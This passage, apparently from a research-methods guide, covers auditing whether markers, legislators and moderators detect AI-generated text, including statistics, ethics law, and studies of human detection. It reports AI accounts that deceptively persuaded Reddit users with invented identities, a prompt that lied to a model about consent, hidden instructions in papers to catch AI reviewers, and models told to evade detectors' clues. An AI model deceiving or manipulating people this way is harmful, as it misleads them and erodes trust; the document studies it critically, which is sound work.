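The model estimates the effect of origin as a single number. The next three terms are random effects, so the model estimates how much they vary across markers or texts and treats the markers and texts in the audit as samples from larger populations. In the statistical language R, the formula is `mark ~ ai + (ai | marker) + (1 | text)`. The logistic version, for pass or fail decisions, has the same structure. If the outcome is whether the overseer says "AI", the coefficient for origin in a probit version without random effects is d′, and adding the random effects allows for differences between markers and texts.

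Barr, Levy and colleagues (2011) found that omitting terms such as the marker's own response to AI can inflate false positives "catastrophically", although the model is easier to fit without them. In the variance formula above, the marker's response adds the variance of the individual markers' gaps, divided by n, so the number of markers matters more when they disagree about AI. Judd and colleagues would start with every term the design can support and drop the more complicated interactions only if the software can't fit the model.

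The individual responses are also worth knowing for their own sake. An average penalty of three marks could mean that every marker takes off three, or that one in four takes off twelve and the rest take off nothing. In the second case, a student's penalty depends on which marker they get. An average of zero could also mean that some markers reward fluent AI prose and others penalise it just as much.

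Identifying individual harsh markers takes far more data than measuring the average gap between marks for human and AI essays. If each marker reads five human and five AI essays, all different from her colleagues', her gap has a standard error of about 6.3 marks, using the same figures as before. That is too imprecise to justify disciplining her. But the spread of gaps across many markers can show whether a few are much harsher than the rest. The standard deviation would be about 6.3 marks if every marker took three marks off AI essays, and about 8.2 if one in four took off twelve and the rest took off none. A hundred markers would usually be enough to distinguish these cases. The hiring study by Kline, Rose and Walters could compare individual companies because each received hundreds of applications.

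### When no difference appears

An audit that finds no significant difference may have been too small to detect one. With 200 letters per arm and reply rates of 17.5% and 15.5%, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −5 to 9 percentage points. This result is consistent with no bias, but also with legislators' offices ignoring about half of the AI-generated letters they would otherwise have answered.

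Evidence of equal treatment requires an equivalence test. The researcher first fixes a margin, the largest gap that would not matter. She then tests two hypotheses: that the true gap favours human work by at least the margin, and that it favours AI work by at least the margin. If she rejects both at the 5% level, she concludes that the gap lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap fits inside the margin.

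These four imaginary audits use a margin of five points:

| Letters per arm | Replies, human | Replies, AI | 90% interval for the gap | Significant difference? | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 17.5% | 15.5% | −4.1 to 8.1 | No | No |
| 1,000 | 17.0% | 11.0% | 3.5 to 8.5 | Yes | No |
| 2,000 | 17.0% | 16.5% | −1.4 to 2.4 | No | Yes |
| 5,900 | 17.3% | 15.4% | 0.8 to 3.0 | Yes | Yes |

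The smallest audit is inconclusive. The largest shows that AI letters get fewer replies, with a shortfall of less than five points.

Establishing equivalence takes a large sample. With reply rates around 17% and no true difference, a study needs about 970 letters per arm to have 80% power with a five-point margin, 2,700 with a three-point margin and 6,000 with a two-point margin. The researcher must choose the margin before seeing the data, since afterwards she could always pick one just wide enough to contain the confidence interval. A university might base the margin on how far apart two markers' grades can be before it calls in a third. Letters to legislators have no such convention, so any margin will be somewhat arbitrary.

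An audit can pass an equivalence test because nearly all the items get the same result. Lahey and Beasley warn that if résumés are so poor that no applicant gets a call, equal treatment doesn't show whether employers discriminate. Similarly, if only 2% of human-written essays and 2% of AI-generated essays passed, the results would easily fit within a five-point margin. Researchers should therefore pilot the items to check that a fair number pass and a fair number fail.

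Contaminated controls also make the test too easy to pass, because they shrink the measured gap. If AI wrote a quarter of the supposedly human essays, the researcher should reduce a five-point margin to 3.75 points.

### What to preregister

Preregistration means filing a dated plan before collecting data, so readers can tell which analyses the researcher chose in advance. Lahey and Beasley favour it but don't want it to discourage exploration, since an audit is often the first look at how a group of people makes decisions. The plan only has to show which results are exploratory.

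The researcher should first settle the primary outcome. An audit of markers could report marks, passes, flags, comments and time spent on each script. If these five outcomes were independent and none really differed, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one came out significant at the 5% level. Naming one as primary in advance prevents the researcher from choosing the most striking result later. She can still report the others, and Lahey and Beasley recommend doing so where a field has no agreed measure. For instance, some hiring studies count any positive reply, while others count only invitations to interview.

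A flag needs a written definition, because overseers seldom write "I suspect AI". Researchers might count any report to the exams office, before the marks are final, that a script may not be the candidate's own work. They would then have to specify in the plan whether a margin note such as "strangely generic" counts, and whether suspected plagiarism does. Two people who don't know the scripts' origins should classify the comments independently, and the plan should include a rule for settling their disagreements.

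Exclusions can greatly change a result. When Balfe and colleagues dropped the emails most likely to have aroused suspicion, their estimate of discrimination by mortgage lenders more than doubled. They had good reasons, but a researcher who was free to decide on exclusions afterwards could choose between very different findings. The plan should specify how to treat items that bounce or that a filter stops, overseers who guess that they are in a test, and replies that arrive late. It should also specify whether the primary analysis covers every item sent or only those that someone read.

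The stopping rule sets when data collection ends. If there is no real difference, a researcher who tests the results after each fifth of the data, and stops as soon as p falls below 0.05, will wrongly find one about 14% of the time instead of 5%. The simplest rule is to stop at a fixed number of items. If she wants the option of stopping early, she can use a stricter threshold for every test, about 0.016 for five equally spaced tests.

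Looking at the data for other reasons is fine, and Lahey and Beasley think it necessary. An email provider may start sending every message to spam, or a new assistant may put résumés in a holding folder instead of sending them out. The researcher can catch such failures by checking the number of items delivered and the overall response rate, without separating the responses by origin. The researcher should also specify in the plan what would end the audit early for reasons unrelated to its results. For example, an audit of markers could stop once two of them have detected the test, which is when Weichselbaumer stopped using matched applications.

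## Consent, deception and the law

Researchers usually run audits without asking for consent first, because a marker who has agreed to take part in a study of AI-generated essays knows that there are some to find. That knowledge would make the audit close to blind judging. But research on people normally requires consent, so someone has to approve the exception.

### When an ethics board can waive consent

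In the United States, the decision falls to a university's ethics committee, known as an institutional review board. The rule for federally funded research is 45 CFR 46.116(f), and many universities apply it to their other studies too. A board may waive consent if the study meets these conditions:

- It poses no more than minimal risk, meaning no more harm or discomfort than people meet in daily life or routine tests.
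- Researchers could not practicably carry it out without the waiver.
- If it uses identifiable private information, researchers could not practicably do without the identifying details.
- The waiver will not harm participants' rights or welfare.
- Researchers tell participants more about the study afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

An advisory committee to the US Department of Health and Human Services explains in *Attachment D* that the rule exists because a study's methods, setting or population can make consent inappropriate.

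Much depends on how "practicably" is interpreted. The University of Nebraska Medical Center tells its researchers that inconvenience and cost generally don't count, and that they need a clear reason why they couldn't use people who had consented. A university that wants to know whether markers can tell AI essays from students' essays when they try can recruit volunteers, so it needs no waiver. But if it wants to know whether markers notice AI essays during ordinary marking, asking them first would spoil the result.

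An audit study may not meet the minimal-risk standard. Marking one more essay is harmless, but a marker on a yearly contract could lose her job if her manager learned that she had missed every planted script. Because the risk comes mostly from how the data are handled, an ethics board can reasonably ask who will see individual results and when the researcher will destroy them.

Europe has no single equivalent for social research. Universities run their own ethics committees, some of which can only advise. The closest thing to a common rule is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data rather than participation in a study. It doesn't always require consent, because a public university can often rely on its task of doing public-interest research. But it normally requires researchers to tell people that they are collecting data about them.

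Article 14 of the GDPR lifts the duty to tell people how their data is used if telling them would seriously impair the research. This exception applies to data obtained from elsewhere, such as an official's email address on a public website. Article 13 has no such exception, and it covers data collected directly from the person, which seems to include a marker's grades or an official's reply. Article 85 requires member states to make exemptions for academic expression where they are needed, and countries have done so in different ways. A researcher in Europe therefore needs advice from the university's data protection officer as well as its ethics committee.

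### What an audit costs other people

The most predictable burden on overseers is lost time. In the field experiment with American state legislators, researchers sent 32,398 emails. If each email took three minutes to deal with, the total was about 1,600 hours, or forty working weeks. The true figure could easily be different, since legislators answered only about one email in six. If an answered email took ten minutes and an unanswered one half a minute, the total would be about 1,100 hours. Either total is less than 15 minutes for each of the roughly 7,000 legislators. But several research teams may be writing to the same offices, and an ethics board sees only its own university's studies.

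A planted exam script takes perhaps twenty minutes to mark, and the university can pay the marker for that time. A fake manuscript may take an editor and several unpaid reviewers a day or more between them, unless the researcher withdraws it before review.

An audit can also harm people who aren't being tested. A fictitious paper may take a real author's place at a conference. Planted scripts with high marks can lower real students' grades if the exam is graded on a curve, but the exams office can prevent this by removing the scripts before it sets the grade boundaries.

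False accusations are harder to undo. If markers hear that some scripts are AI-generated and start reporting scripts more readily, their false-alarm rate might rise from 1% to 2%. Among 5,000 honest scripts, that would mean 50 more accused students. The researcher can stop a misconduct case over a planted script, but would have to reveal the audit to stop one over a real student's work. Ethics applications could easily overlook these students because they tend to concentrate on the people under study, who here are the markers.

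Audits may also make overseers trust genuine senders less. In the fourth week of Balfe and colleagues' audit, mortgage lenders stopped answering many of the test emails, and some may have ignored real customers too. This is a guess, because the researchers recorded only replies to their own emails. Legislators could likewise become suspicious of real constituents.

The most serious risk to overseers is that someone identifies them. Removing names isn't enough if only one person in a department marks medieval Welsh. The researcher can report results for groups only, keep the list of names apart from the marks, and destroy it after the follow-up questions. Before the audit starts, the university should also promise in writing not to use the results in appraisals.

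There is little good evidence on how people feel after an audit, and most of it consists of complaints. *Sending politicians fake emails is sometimes necessary* (Gaddis, Crabtree and nine colleagues, 2021) responded to British MPs who had objected to emails from fictional constituents. Academics had sent the emails during the pandemic to study how politicians responded to financial hardship under lockdown. Complaints show that some people mind a great deal, but they come only from people who found out. Researchers who tell overseers about an audit afterwards could also ask them in a short survey whether they thought it was acceptable.

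### Weighing the costs against the benefits

The political scientists Crabtree and Dhima (2022) set out a cost–benefit framework for audits in *Auditing ethics*. They argue that anyone who questions an audit on ethical grounds must also consider how much other methods would reveal about the same problem. They recommend reducing harm and improving the quality of the research.

The usual alternative to auditing overseers is a blind judging experiment with volunteers, so only the benefit an audit adds to that experiment should be weighed against the deception. An audit could add a lot if nobody knows whether markers flag AI essays unprompted, but little if three similar universities have already published consistent results.

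Under this framework, a small audit can be worse than a large one because it takes up people's time with little chance of detecting an effect. Sending 200 letters per arm would take 20 hours of legislators' staff time, at three minutes per letter, and would have about an 8% chance of detecting the gap in reply rates that the legislators' experiment found. Sending 5,900 per arm would take 590 hours and have an 80% chance.

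Researchers have little incentive to count those hours because they don't pay for them. Butler and Desposato (2022), in *Proposing a Compensation Requirement for Audit Studies*, suggest that researchers donate time or money to the communities their audit affects, preregister the donation, and give proof of it when they publish. At $25 an hour, the larger audit would cost $14,750. Butler and Desposato expect such a charge to discourage excessively large or low-value studies. It would also favour well-funded universities, and the people audited would still be deceived.

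Writing in 2012 about experiments on public officials, the political scientist Gwyneth McClendon observed that boards allow waivers of consent when the intervention is ordinary, the question has high social value, and asking first would damage the results. She applied this to both officials and ordinary citizens. Researchers who audit officials often add that scrutiny comes with the job, that officials expect less privacy, and that answering letters is part of their routine work.

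Some of them also limit their emails to simple requests for information, such as how to apply for an internship, so that the experiment can't influence policy. An audit of AI-generated advocacy can't easily do this. A legislator who receives invented letters about gun control may get a false idea of what voters want, even if she answers none of them.

The argument about public scrutiny is also weaker for exam markers and forum moderators. They judge other people's work, but they did not run for public office, and many are volunteers or poorly paid.

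### The experiment on r/changemyview

The best-known dispute over secret tests with AI text began on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum. Users post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a point called a delta to anyone who changes their mind. The forum bans undisclosed AI content.

In April 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich asked their faculty's ethics committee to review a project on whether AI could reduce political polarisation. One of the project's four studies would use AI agents in online forums. According to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*, the committee called that study "exceptionally challenging". It advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The committee had no power to enforce these recommendations.

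The researchers posted from November 2024 to March 2025 and followed neither of the last two recommendations. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports a total of 1,783 AI-generated comments over about four months. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes the method. For each post, AI models wrote sixteen possible replies, an AI judge ranked them, and the researchers posted the top-ranked one after a random delay. Some replies were generic, and others came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. A third group used personal details, including age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another AI model had inferred from the user's earlier posts.

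The researchers lied to that second model in its instructions, telling it that the users had given informed consent and that it therefore need not worry about ethics or privacy. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* quotes this wording from material the researchers had published themselves.

Many of the AI accounts used made-up biographies. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed had an AI model classify 1,532 of the comments and found that 43% claimed some personal identity or experience.

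#### The complaint and the defence

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and asked to tell the forum's members about it. The moderators asked for an apology and complained to the university, asking it to advise against publication, investigate how the study was approved, and require researchers to get moderators' permission in future. The moderators told the members on 26 April. In *META* (2025), the CMV Mod Team added that the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and that the researchers had switched to personalised ones without consulting it again.

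The researchers admitted breaking the forum's rule and apologised, but maintained that the question was important enough to justify the breach. They argued that announcing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, because real manipulators don't announce themselves. They also pointed out that the forum's users had asked for opposing arguments, and that a person had checked every comment for harm.

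The last point isn't very convincing. The researchers wrote that none of the comments advocated harmful positions, but The Decoder found one account arguing that people born with severe disabilities should be killed. The moderators also rejected the argument from necessity. OpenAI had recently studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the same forum, and Alpert and Adams (2025) note in *‘We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person’* that it recruited people to assess the posts. Crabtree and Dhima would want a board to consider this kind of alternative, although people who know they are assessing arguments may respond differently from people defending their own opinions.

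The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, but judged the experiment's risks minimal and argued that suppressing publication would be out of proportion to the importance of the findings. Outside scholars were much harsher. The title of The Atlantic's article *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025) quotes Amy Bruckman, who has studied online communities for more than two decades. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

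Within days the researchers apologised to the users, decided not to publish, and permanently stopped using the data. One of them reported receiving dozens of death threats. The ethics committee announced stricter reviews and promised to coordinate with online communities before future experiments.

The value of the lost findings is hard to judge. The draft reported success rates of 17% for generic comments and 18% for personalised ones, against about 3% for human commenters. But the AI accounts earned only 137 deltas from 1,783 comments, a rate of less than 8%, so the 17% and 18% figures must exclude many of the comments. Alpert and Adams add that the study didn't control for deleted posts or other bots, so some of the users persuaded may have been AI.

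Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of the AI comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed used. They suggest that rules built around individual consent may miss harm to a community, and that future guidelines may need to require community consultation and ban invented identities. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, Sara Gilbert of Cornell University similarly asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if members no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

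#### How many accounts Reddit caught

Alpert and Adams report that the researchers disclosed 34 accounts and that Reddit removed 21 of them. The moderators' post is consistent with both numbers, though it gives neither. The moderators listed 13 accounts that were still active and explained that Reddit had already removed the others for violating its terms. A Reddit spokesperson told Research Live that the company had identified most of the accounts before the disclosure.

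Reddit caught 21 of the 34 accounts (62%), but this figure doesn't measure human detection alone, because Reddit uses automated tools as well as staff. They may also have reacted to how the accounts behaved rather than to what they wrote. Nobody has reported how many genuine accounts Reddit removed by mistake over the same period. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers.

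The Zurich study measured persuasion and had no matched human-written comments, so it wasn't an audit of overseers. But audits of forum moderators share one of its problems, because ordinary users read the test posts too. Auditors could reduce the harm by choosing dull topics, inventing no personal experiences and deleting posts as soon as the moderators have had a fair chance to act.

In a more cautious experiment on Reddit, *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) used "human" and bot accounts to give awards to users of 12 forums, with short messages of praise or news of a lottery win. They excluded forums on politics and mental health and screened individual posts for sensitive topics. They had ethics approval but did not obtain consent, and they acknowledge a mild form of deception. They decided that collecting more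 data would be hard to justify because the awards didn't seem to benefit anyone. Reddit still shadow-banned two of their "human" accounts, hiding the accounts' activity from other users without telling the researchers.

### The Linux maintainers

A few years earlier, computer scientists at the University of Minnesota had run a covert test that was much closer to an audit of overseers, though it didn't involve AI. Linux, the operating system behind most of the world's servers, relies on maintainers to review every proposed change to its code. In 2020 the researchers used false identities to send them a few changes that seemed to fix small bugs but would have created security flaws, to see whether the maintainers would notice.

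The researchers later said they had warned the maintainers before any of the flawed test changes could become part of Linux. The university's review board had decided that the project wasn't research on human subjects. That was a mistake, because this kind of audit tests a review process by seeing whether its reviewers make errors.

When the affair became widely known in 2021, a leading maintainer barred the whole university from contributing. Developers then went back through hundreds of earlier changes from people at the university, most of which had nothing to do with the study. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper. Three minutes per item would greatly underestimate the work this audit caused, because most of that work came after the audit ended. The audit also affected people who had never received a test item, and Minnesota students and staff who had done nothing wrong.

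### Less deceptive designs

Psychologists disagree about how much deception is acceptable, but *Bending Our Ethics Code* reports that they mostly agree it should be a last resort. Researchers can make an audit less secret in several ways, but each limits what the results can show.

| Design | What it improves | What it costs in validity |
|---|---|---|
| The institution gives permission | Someone responsible can limit harm and stop the audit | Confident institutions are more likely to agree, and managers may warn staff |
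| Overseers get advance notice | They know that tests take place | They may read more suspiciously |
| Real people send the items | There is no invented sender | Items are harder to match, and volunteers may be unusual |
| Overseers can withdraw their data afterwards | They have a say in the use of their results | Those who did badly may withdraw |
| Researchers use past decisions | There is no deception or extra work | Origin is uncertain and not randomly assigned |
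| Volunteers consent to a blind judging test | There is little or no deception | They know what to look for |

Where an institution is involved, its permission is probably the best starting point. The University of Reading researchers tested markers at their own university, and conferences that hide instructions in papers to catch reviewers using chatbots are also testing their own reviewers. But a manager's permission isn't the staff's consent, and the manager may want to control what the researcher publishes.

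On a volunteer forum, the moderators who could give permission are also the overseers being tested. The r/changemyview moderators told Retraction Watch that they are happy to help researchers who approach them first, but asking them about a specific test would give it away. A commenter on the article borrowed a solution from the philosopher Sissela Bok, which is to ask people to accept a type of secret without revealing each instance. Researchers could ask moderators to allow a few test posts at some point in the next year, and the moderators could set limits or refuse.

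#### Real senders

Landgrave (2021) distinguishes three kinds of deception in audits of officials: about who the sender is, what the sender is doing, and why. He adds that these audits ask officials to do unnecessary work, and tested a less deceptive design on state legislative offices. *Advantages, challenges and limitations of audit experiments with constituents* describes a British study that went further by recruiting MPs' real constituents to send letters stating their own opinions.

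An audit of AI-generated letters could use the same design. Each constituent would explain her view, and an AI system would write it up. A coin toss would decide whether she sent that letter or one she had written herself. The MP would hear a constituent's real opinion, and the reply would go to someone who wanted it. The MP still wouldn't know about the study, but would be misled only about why the letter arrived when it did and, half the time, who had worded it. Recruiting enough constituents would be slow, though, and people willing to write to their MP for a study may not write typical letters.

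Disclosing the research somewhere obscure is a weaker compromise. *Towards Designing Social Interventions For Online Climate Change Denialism Discussions* (2025) identified its Reddit accounts as research bots in their profiles but not in each post, and acknowledges that some users may not have realised this. Moderators often check the profiles of suspicious accounts, so in an audit of moderators this kind of disclosure would also reveal the bots to the best of them.

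#### Telling people afterwards

*On the (Mis)Use of Deception in Web-Based Research* notes that current ethics codes require researchers to debrief participants, which means explaining the deception afterwards, and to let them withdraw their data. Debriefing has to wait until data collection ends, because overseers talk to each other and could reveal the deception.

Withdrawals can distort the result. Suppose 100 markers each read one planted essay and 40 of them flag it. After the debriefing, 5% of those who flagged it and 30% of those who missed it withdraw their data. This leaves 38 who flagged the essay and 42 who didn't, so the hit rate appears to be 47.5% instead of 40%. The researcher can't use the missing answers but does know that 20 markers withdrew. The true rate would be 38% if all of them had missed the essay and 58% if all had flagged it, and the researcher should report that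 range.

A researcher could reduce this problem by promising markers, before they decide whether to withdraw, that nobody, including their employer, will see individual results. Deleting the names before the debriefing would make withdrawal requests impossible to honour, so an ethics board should have to approve that.

#### Archives and volunteers

Isley and colleagues' study of admissions essays shows how much researchers can learn from decisions overseers have already made, without anyone having to read a fake application.

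Using archives can still raise ethical problems. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper that its researchers retracted after distress in the online community they had studied. It also cites a 2021 review of studies using Reddit data, only 13.9% of which mentioned an ethics board or something similar.

Researchers can run tests on consenting volunteers that would be indefensible in a field experiment. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants knew they were talking to an AI system. The consent form warned them that some information might be inaccurate, and everyone the AI had tried to persuade of a conspiracy theory received a corrective debriefing. A detection study can likewise show volunteers offensive or false AI-generated posts that no researcher should show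 to a forum's users.

### Platform rules and the law

An ethics board can waive consent but not a website's terms of use. Reddit requires users to follow its own rules and those of each forum. One r/changemyview moderator told Retraction Watch that the Zurich accounts had also broken Reddit's ban on misleading impersonation. According to Novaknown's *Reddit Sells 'Human Conversation' It Doesn't Check Is Human* (2026), Reddit asks an account to prove that a person is behind it only when it already suspects a bot. This patchy enforcement makes covert accounts easier to run but doesn't make them permissible.

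AI suppliers also set terms of use. According to Jaidka and Ahmed, OpenAI's usage policies restrict false online engagement and require that people be told when they are interacting with an automated system. Journals and exam boards commonly require people to declare that they wrote the work they submit. A researcher who signs such a declaration falsely may be breaking an agreement, unless the journal or exam board has authorised the audit.

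Breaking a website's terms is not usually a crime in itself. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal court in Washington ruled that American researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination with fake accounts would not breach the main US law against computer hacking merely by violating the sites' terms. A company can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract, and courts elsewhere may rule differently.

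The EU's AI Act adds duties of its own in Article 50. As passed in 2024, the Act made these apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving AI systems already on the market longer to comply with the duty to mark their output, so researchers should check the current text for that deadline. The duties affect different kinds of audit:

- **Direct interaction.** Providers must design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know it is AI, unless this is obvious. An essay in a marker's pile doesn't involve any interaction with the system. A bot that argues with forum users does, and a researcher who built the bot might count as its provider.
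- **Marking output.** Providers must mark AI-generated text in a way that machines can detect. If the mark survives copying, a university's software could identify planted essays before a marker reads them.
- **Published text.** Those who use AI must disclose that it generated text which they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. This wouldn't normally cover exam scripts, private letters or manuscripts under review, but it could cover a political post on a forum.

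The duty to disclose that published text is AI-generated doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. The Zurich researchers reviewed every comment, but anyone who posts under false names would struggle to show that they held editorial responsibility.

The Act also exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A commercial chatbot doesn't qualify just because a researcher uses it. A model that a university trained for a single audit might qualify, but its essays would be less like students' AI-generated work than essays from the chatbots students use.

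## How well people recognise machine text when asked, and how they react to a label

In early blind experiments, people were bad at recognising machine text. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Elizabeth Clark and colleagues found in 2021 that untrained readers couldn't tell the writing of GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, from human writing, and that training raised their accuracy only to about 55%. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch and colleagues ran six experiments in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or AI had written self-introductions, and they were right 50% to 52% of the time.

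Models have improved since then, but many readers now use them every day, so these figures could be out of date in either direction.

### Most readers do little better than guessing

*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and early 2026 on whether people can recognise AI-generated text, images and voices. Of the 24 accuracy estimates for text, only two were clearly above 50%. Accuracy averaged 58% for personal statements, essays and academic manuscripts.

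The count of two in 24 understates how well people recognise machine text, because Ramos based each margin of error on the number of readers and ignored how many texts each one judged. In one study, two people who rate applicants to a physical therapy programme identified AI-generated statements with 97% and 99% accuracy. With a sample size of two, the margin of error runs from about 33% to 100%, so Ramos's method can't distinguish this result from guessing. Treating every judgment as independent, however, would make the margins too narrow. Other experiments have also found some ability. In *A moral Turing test*, accuracy was consistently above chance but below 75%.

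The most sweeping negative result is in *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026). Visitors to a website read fragments of news and rated them on a slider from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". Six models, of which GPT-4o was the newest, wrote the machine fragments. The average ratings of human and machine fragments differed by 0.04 standard deviations (Cohen's d), and the researchers concluded that people can't tell them apart.

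The data don't support such a firm answer. About 98% of the fragments were machine-written. If participants saw them in that proportion, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments concerned human text, and the true difference could be anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.33. The total of 2,318 also conflicts with the paper's report that 1,054 participants each judged at least five fragments, which would make more than 5,000 judgments.

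Loth and colleagues also found that accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 fragments and fell after about 30, when participants increasingly answered "fake". This could matter to a marker with forty scripts, but three-quarters of the participants judged 22 fragments or fewer, so the evidence for the decline comes from the few who judged more than 30.

### Eight urologists and sixty abstracts

Hack, Resnik and colleagues (*Confidence without consensus?*, 2026) ran a better-controlled test. They took 15 published urology studies, removed the titles, authors and original abstracts, and had three AI models each write a new abstract for every study from what remained. Eight urologists, seven of them still in training, read all 60 abstracts, including the originals, and answered "human", "AI" or "unsure" for each.

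Leaving out the few "unsure" answers, the urologists identified 49.3% of the AI abstracts and 62.4% of the human ones. They therefore wrongly called 37.6% of the human abstracts AI, which gives an overall d′ of about 0.3. The results varied by model:

| Writer of the abstract | Judged to be AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 37.6% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50.9% | 0.34 |
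| GPT-5.5 | 56.8% | 0.49 |

The urologists said "AI" 12 percentage points more often for AI abstracts than for human ones. Random guessing would also have given a figure close to the 49.3%, but it would have produced no such gap. They seem to have been slightly able to recognise GPT's and Gemini's abstracts, but barely able to recognise Claude's. GPT's abstracts contained about twice as many numbers as those from any other source, which may have made them easier to recognise.

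The study's main significance test compared the urologists' accuracy on human abstracts with their accuracy on AI abstracts. That comparison measures how readily they answered "AI", but it is weak evidence of whether they could tell the two apart.

The urologists' confidence did not predict their accuracy, and those who rated their confidence 4 out of 5 were right 49.8% of the time. They also agreed with one another no more than expected by chance, so asking a second urologist to confirm a suspicion would have added little. The human abstracts came from 2025 and 2026, so some may have been written with AI help, which would have made the task harder. However, their lengths varied much more than those of the AI abstracts, which could have helped the urologists tell them apart.

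Hack had run a similar test in otolaryngology with 20 clinicians, who were right 44.7% of the time. They also found Claude's text hard to recognise, but unlike the urologists, they were more suspicious of the human abstracts. How readily readers say "AI" may therefore depend on the field and on which texts they are shown.

In *Ability of AI detection tools and humans to accurately identify different forms*, Cheng, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked five specialists to judge how much AI had contributed to article introductions. The texts were introductions from 30 articles on healthcare simulation, all published before ChatGPT, and four GPT-4o versions of each, ranging from a light edit to a text written from the title alone. The specialists picked the correct level of AI involvement, out of five, 19% of the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

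The specialists failed even at the extremes, though the score may seem harsh because choosing the neighbouring level also counted as a mistake. They gave a clear verdict of "all human" or "all AI" on 18 of the purely human texts, and 13 of those verdicts were "all AI". Of their 13 clear verdicts on purely AI texts, 10 were "all human".

### When the judge can ask questions

Judges in a Turing test have more evidence because they can question the writer. In Jones and Bergen (2026), *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers took turns exchanging messages with a person and an AI system at the same time. After up to five minutes, they chose which one was human. Some AI systems had only basic instructions, while others also had the persona of an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. The study included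 ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, to check that the judges were paying attention.

| AI system | Students who chose it as the human | Online workers who chose it as the human |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

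If judges couldn't tell the AI from a person, they would pick the AI as the human half the time. They picked GPT-4.5 with the persona 73% of the time overall, a d′ of about −0.9. They had noticed a real difference between the model and the people but mistook it for a sign of being human. In a later version with 15-minute conversations, online workers picked GPT-5 with the persona as the human 59% of the time.

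Instructing GPT-4.5 to adopt a persona raised the rate at which judges took it for human from 36% to 73%. An audit that uses an AI system's ordinary output may therefore reveal little about how well overseers detect text from people who write better prompts. The most accurate judges typed nonsense or told their conversation partner to ignore its previous instructions. A marker can't test a finished essay this way, but she could question the student who submitted it.

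### Five people who could tell

A small group of readers did far better than any of these judges. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to judge newspaper and magazine articles of under 1,000 words. For each real article, an AI model wrote another with the same title, subtitle and approximate length. The freelancers earned $2 per article for giving a verdict, rating their confidence and writing a paragraph explaining their reasons.

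Five people first judged whether each of the same 60 articles was AI-generated. Four didn't use AI models for writing and did no better than chance. The fifth edited AI-generated text every day and was almost perfect. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar experience, who did about as well.

On those 60 articles, the five experienced readers caught 92.7% of GPT-4o's articles and wrongly flagged 3.3% of the human ones, a d′ of about 3.3. The other four readers caught 56.7% and wrongly flagged 51.7%, a d′ of about 0.1. They were nearly as confident, with an average self-rating of 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.4 for the experienced readers.

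The experts then judged 240 more articles. Some came from other models, and some had been paraphrased. For the last batch, the researchers paid the experts to list the clues they relied on, then told OpenAI's o1-Pro model to avoid those clues. The five experts' majority verdict was wrong on only one of all 300 articles.

An overseer usually works alone, though, so the individual results matter more. The average expert caught 87% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 5.6% of the human ones. These results are still excellent, but that error rate would produce about two false accusations among forty human-written essays.

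Two experts also did much worse than the average suggests. One took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and caught 17% of o1-Pro's ordinary articles and none of the disguised ones. Another had never used Claude, relied heavily on known AI vocabulary, and wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch that included Claude's. A university that hired one such expert could choose badly and wouldn't be able to tell from how confident the expert sounded.

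### What separates these readers from the others

Experience is the best-supported explanation for the difference between the two groups of freelancers. Both groups judged the same 60 articles under the same conditions, so text length and the choice of model can't account for it.

The readers' written explanations suggest that the experts had learned which words AI models overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", while the inexperienced readers treated any fancy word as a sign of AI. The inexperienced readers also expected people to write more grammatically than AI, when the reverse is true. They treated any neutral tone as a sign of AI too, which produced many false alarms.

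But these comparisons involve only four people in one group and five in the other. The experts used AI for editing, copywriting and creative writing, so they may already have been more attentive readers of prose. Jones and Bergen found that neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots predicted who would do well in their Turing test.

The two findings are compatible if the kind of experience matters. Some of the freelancers who did poorly also used AI models, but not for writing. Someone who asks a chatbot for recipes has less reason to notice its prose than someone who spends the day correcting it. The Turing test also limited messages to 300 characters, and many came from models told to write like a teenager. A reader who had learned to spot AI articles would find few of the usual signs in them.

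#### Length, genre and model

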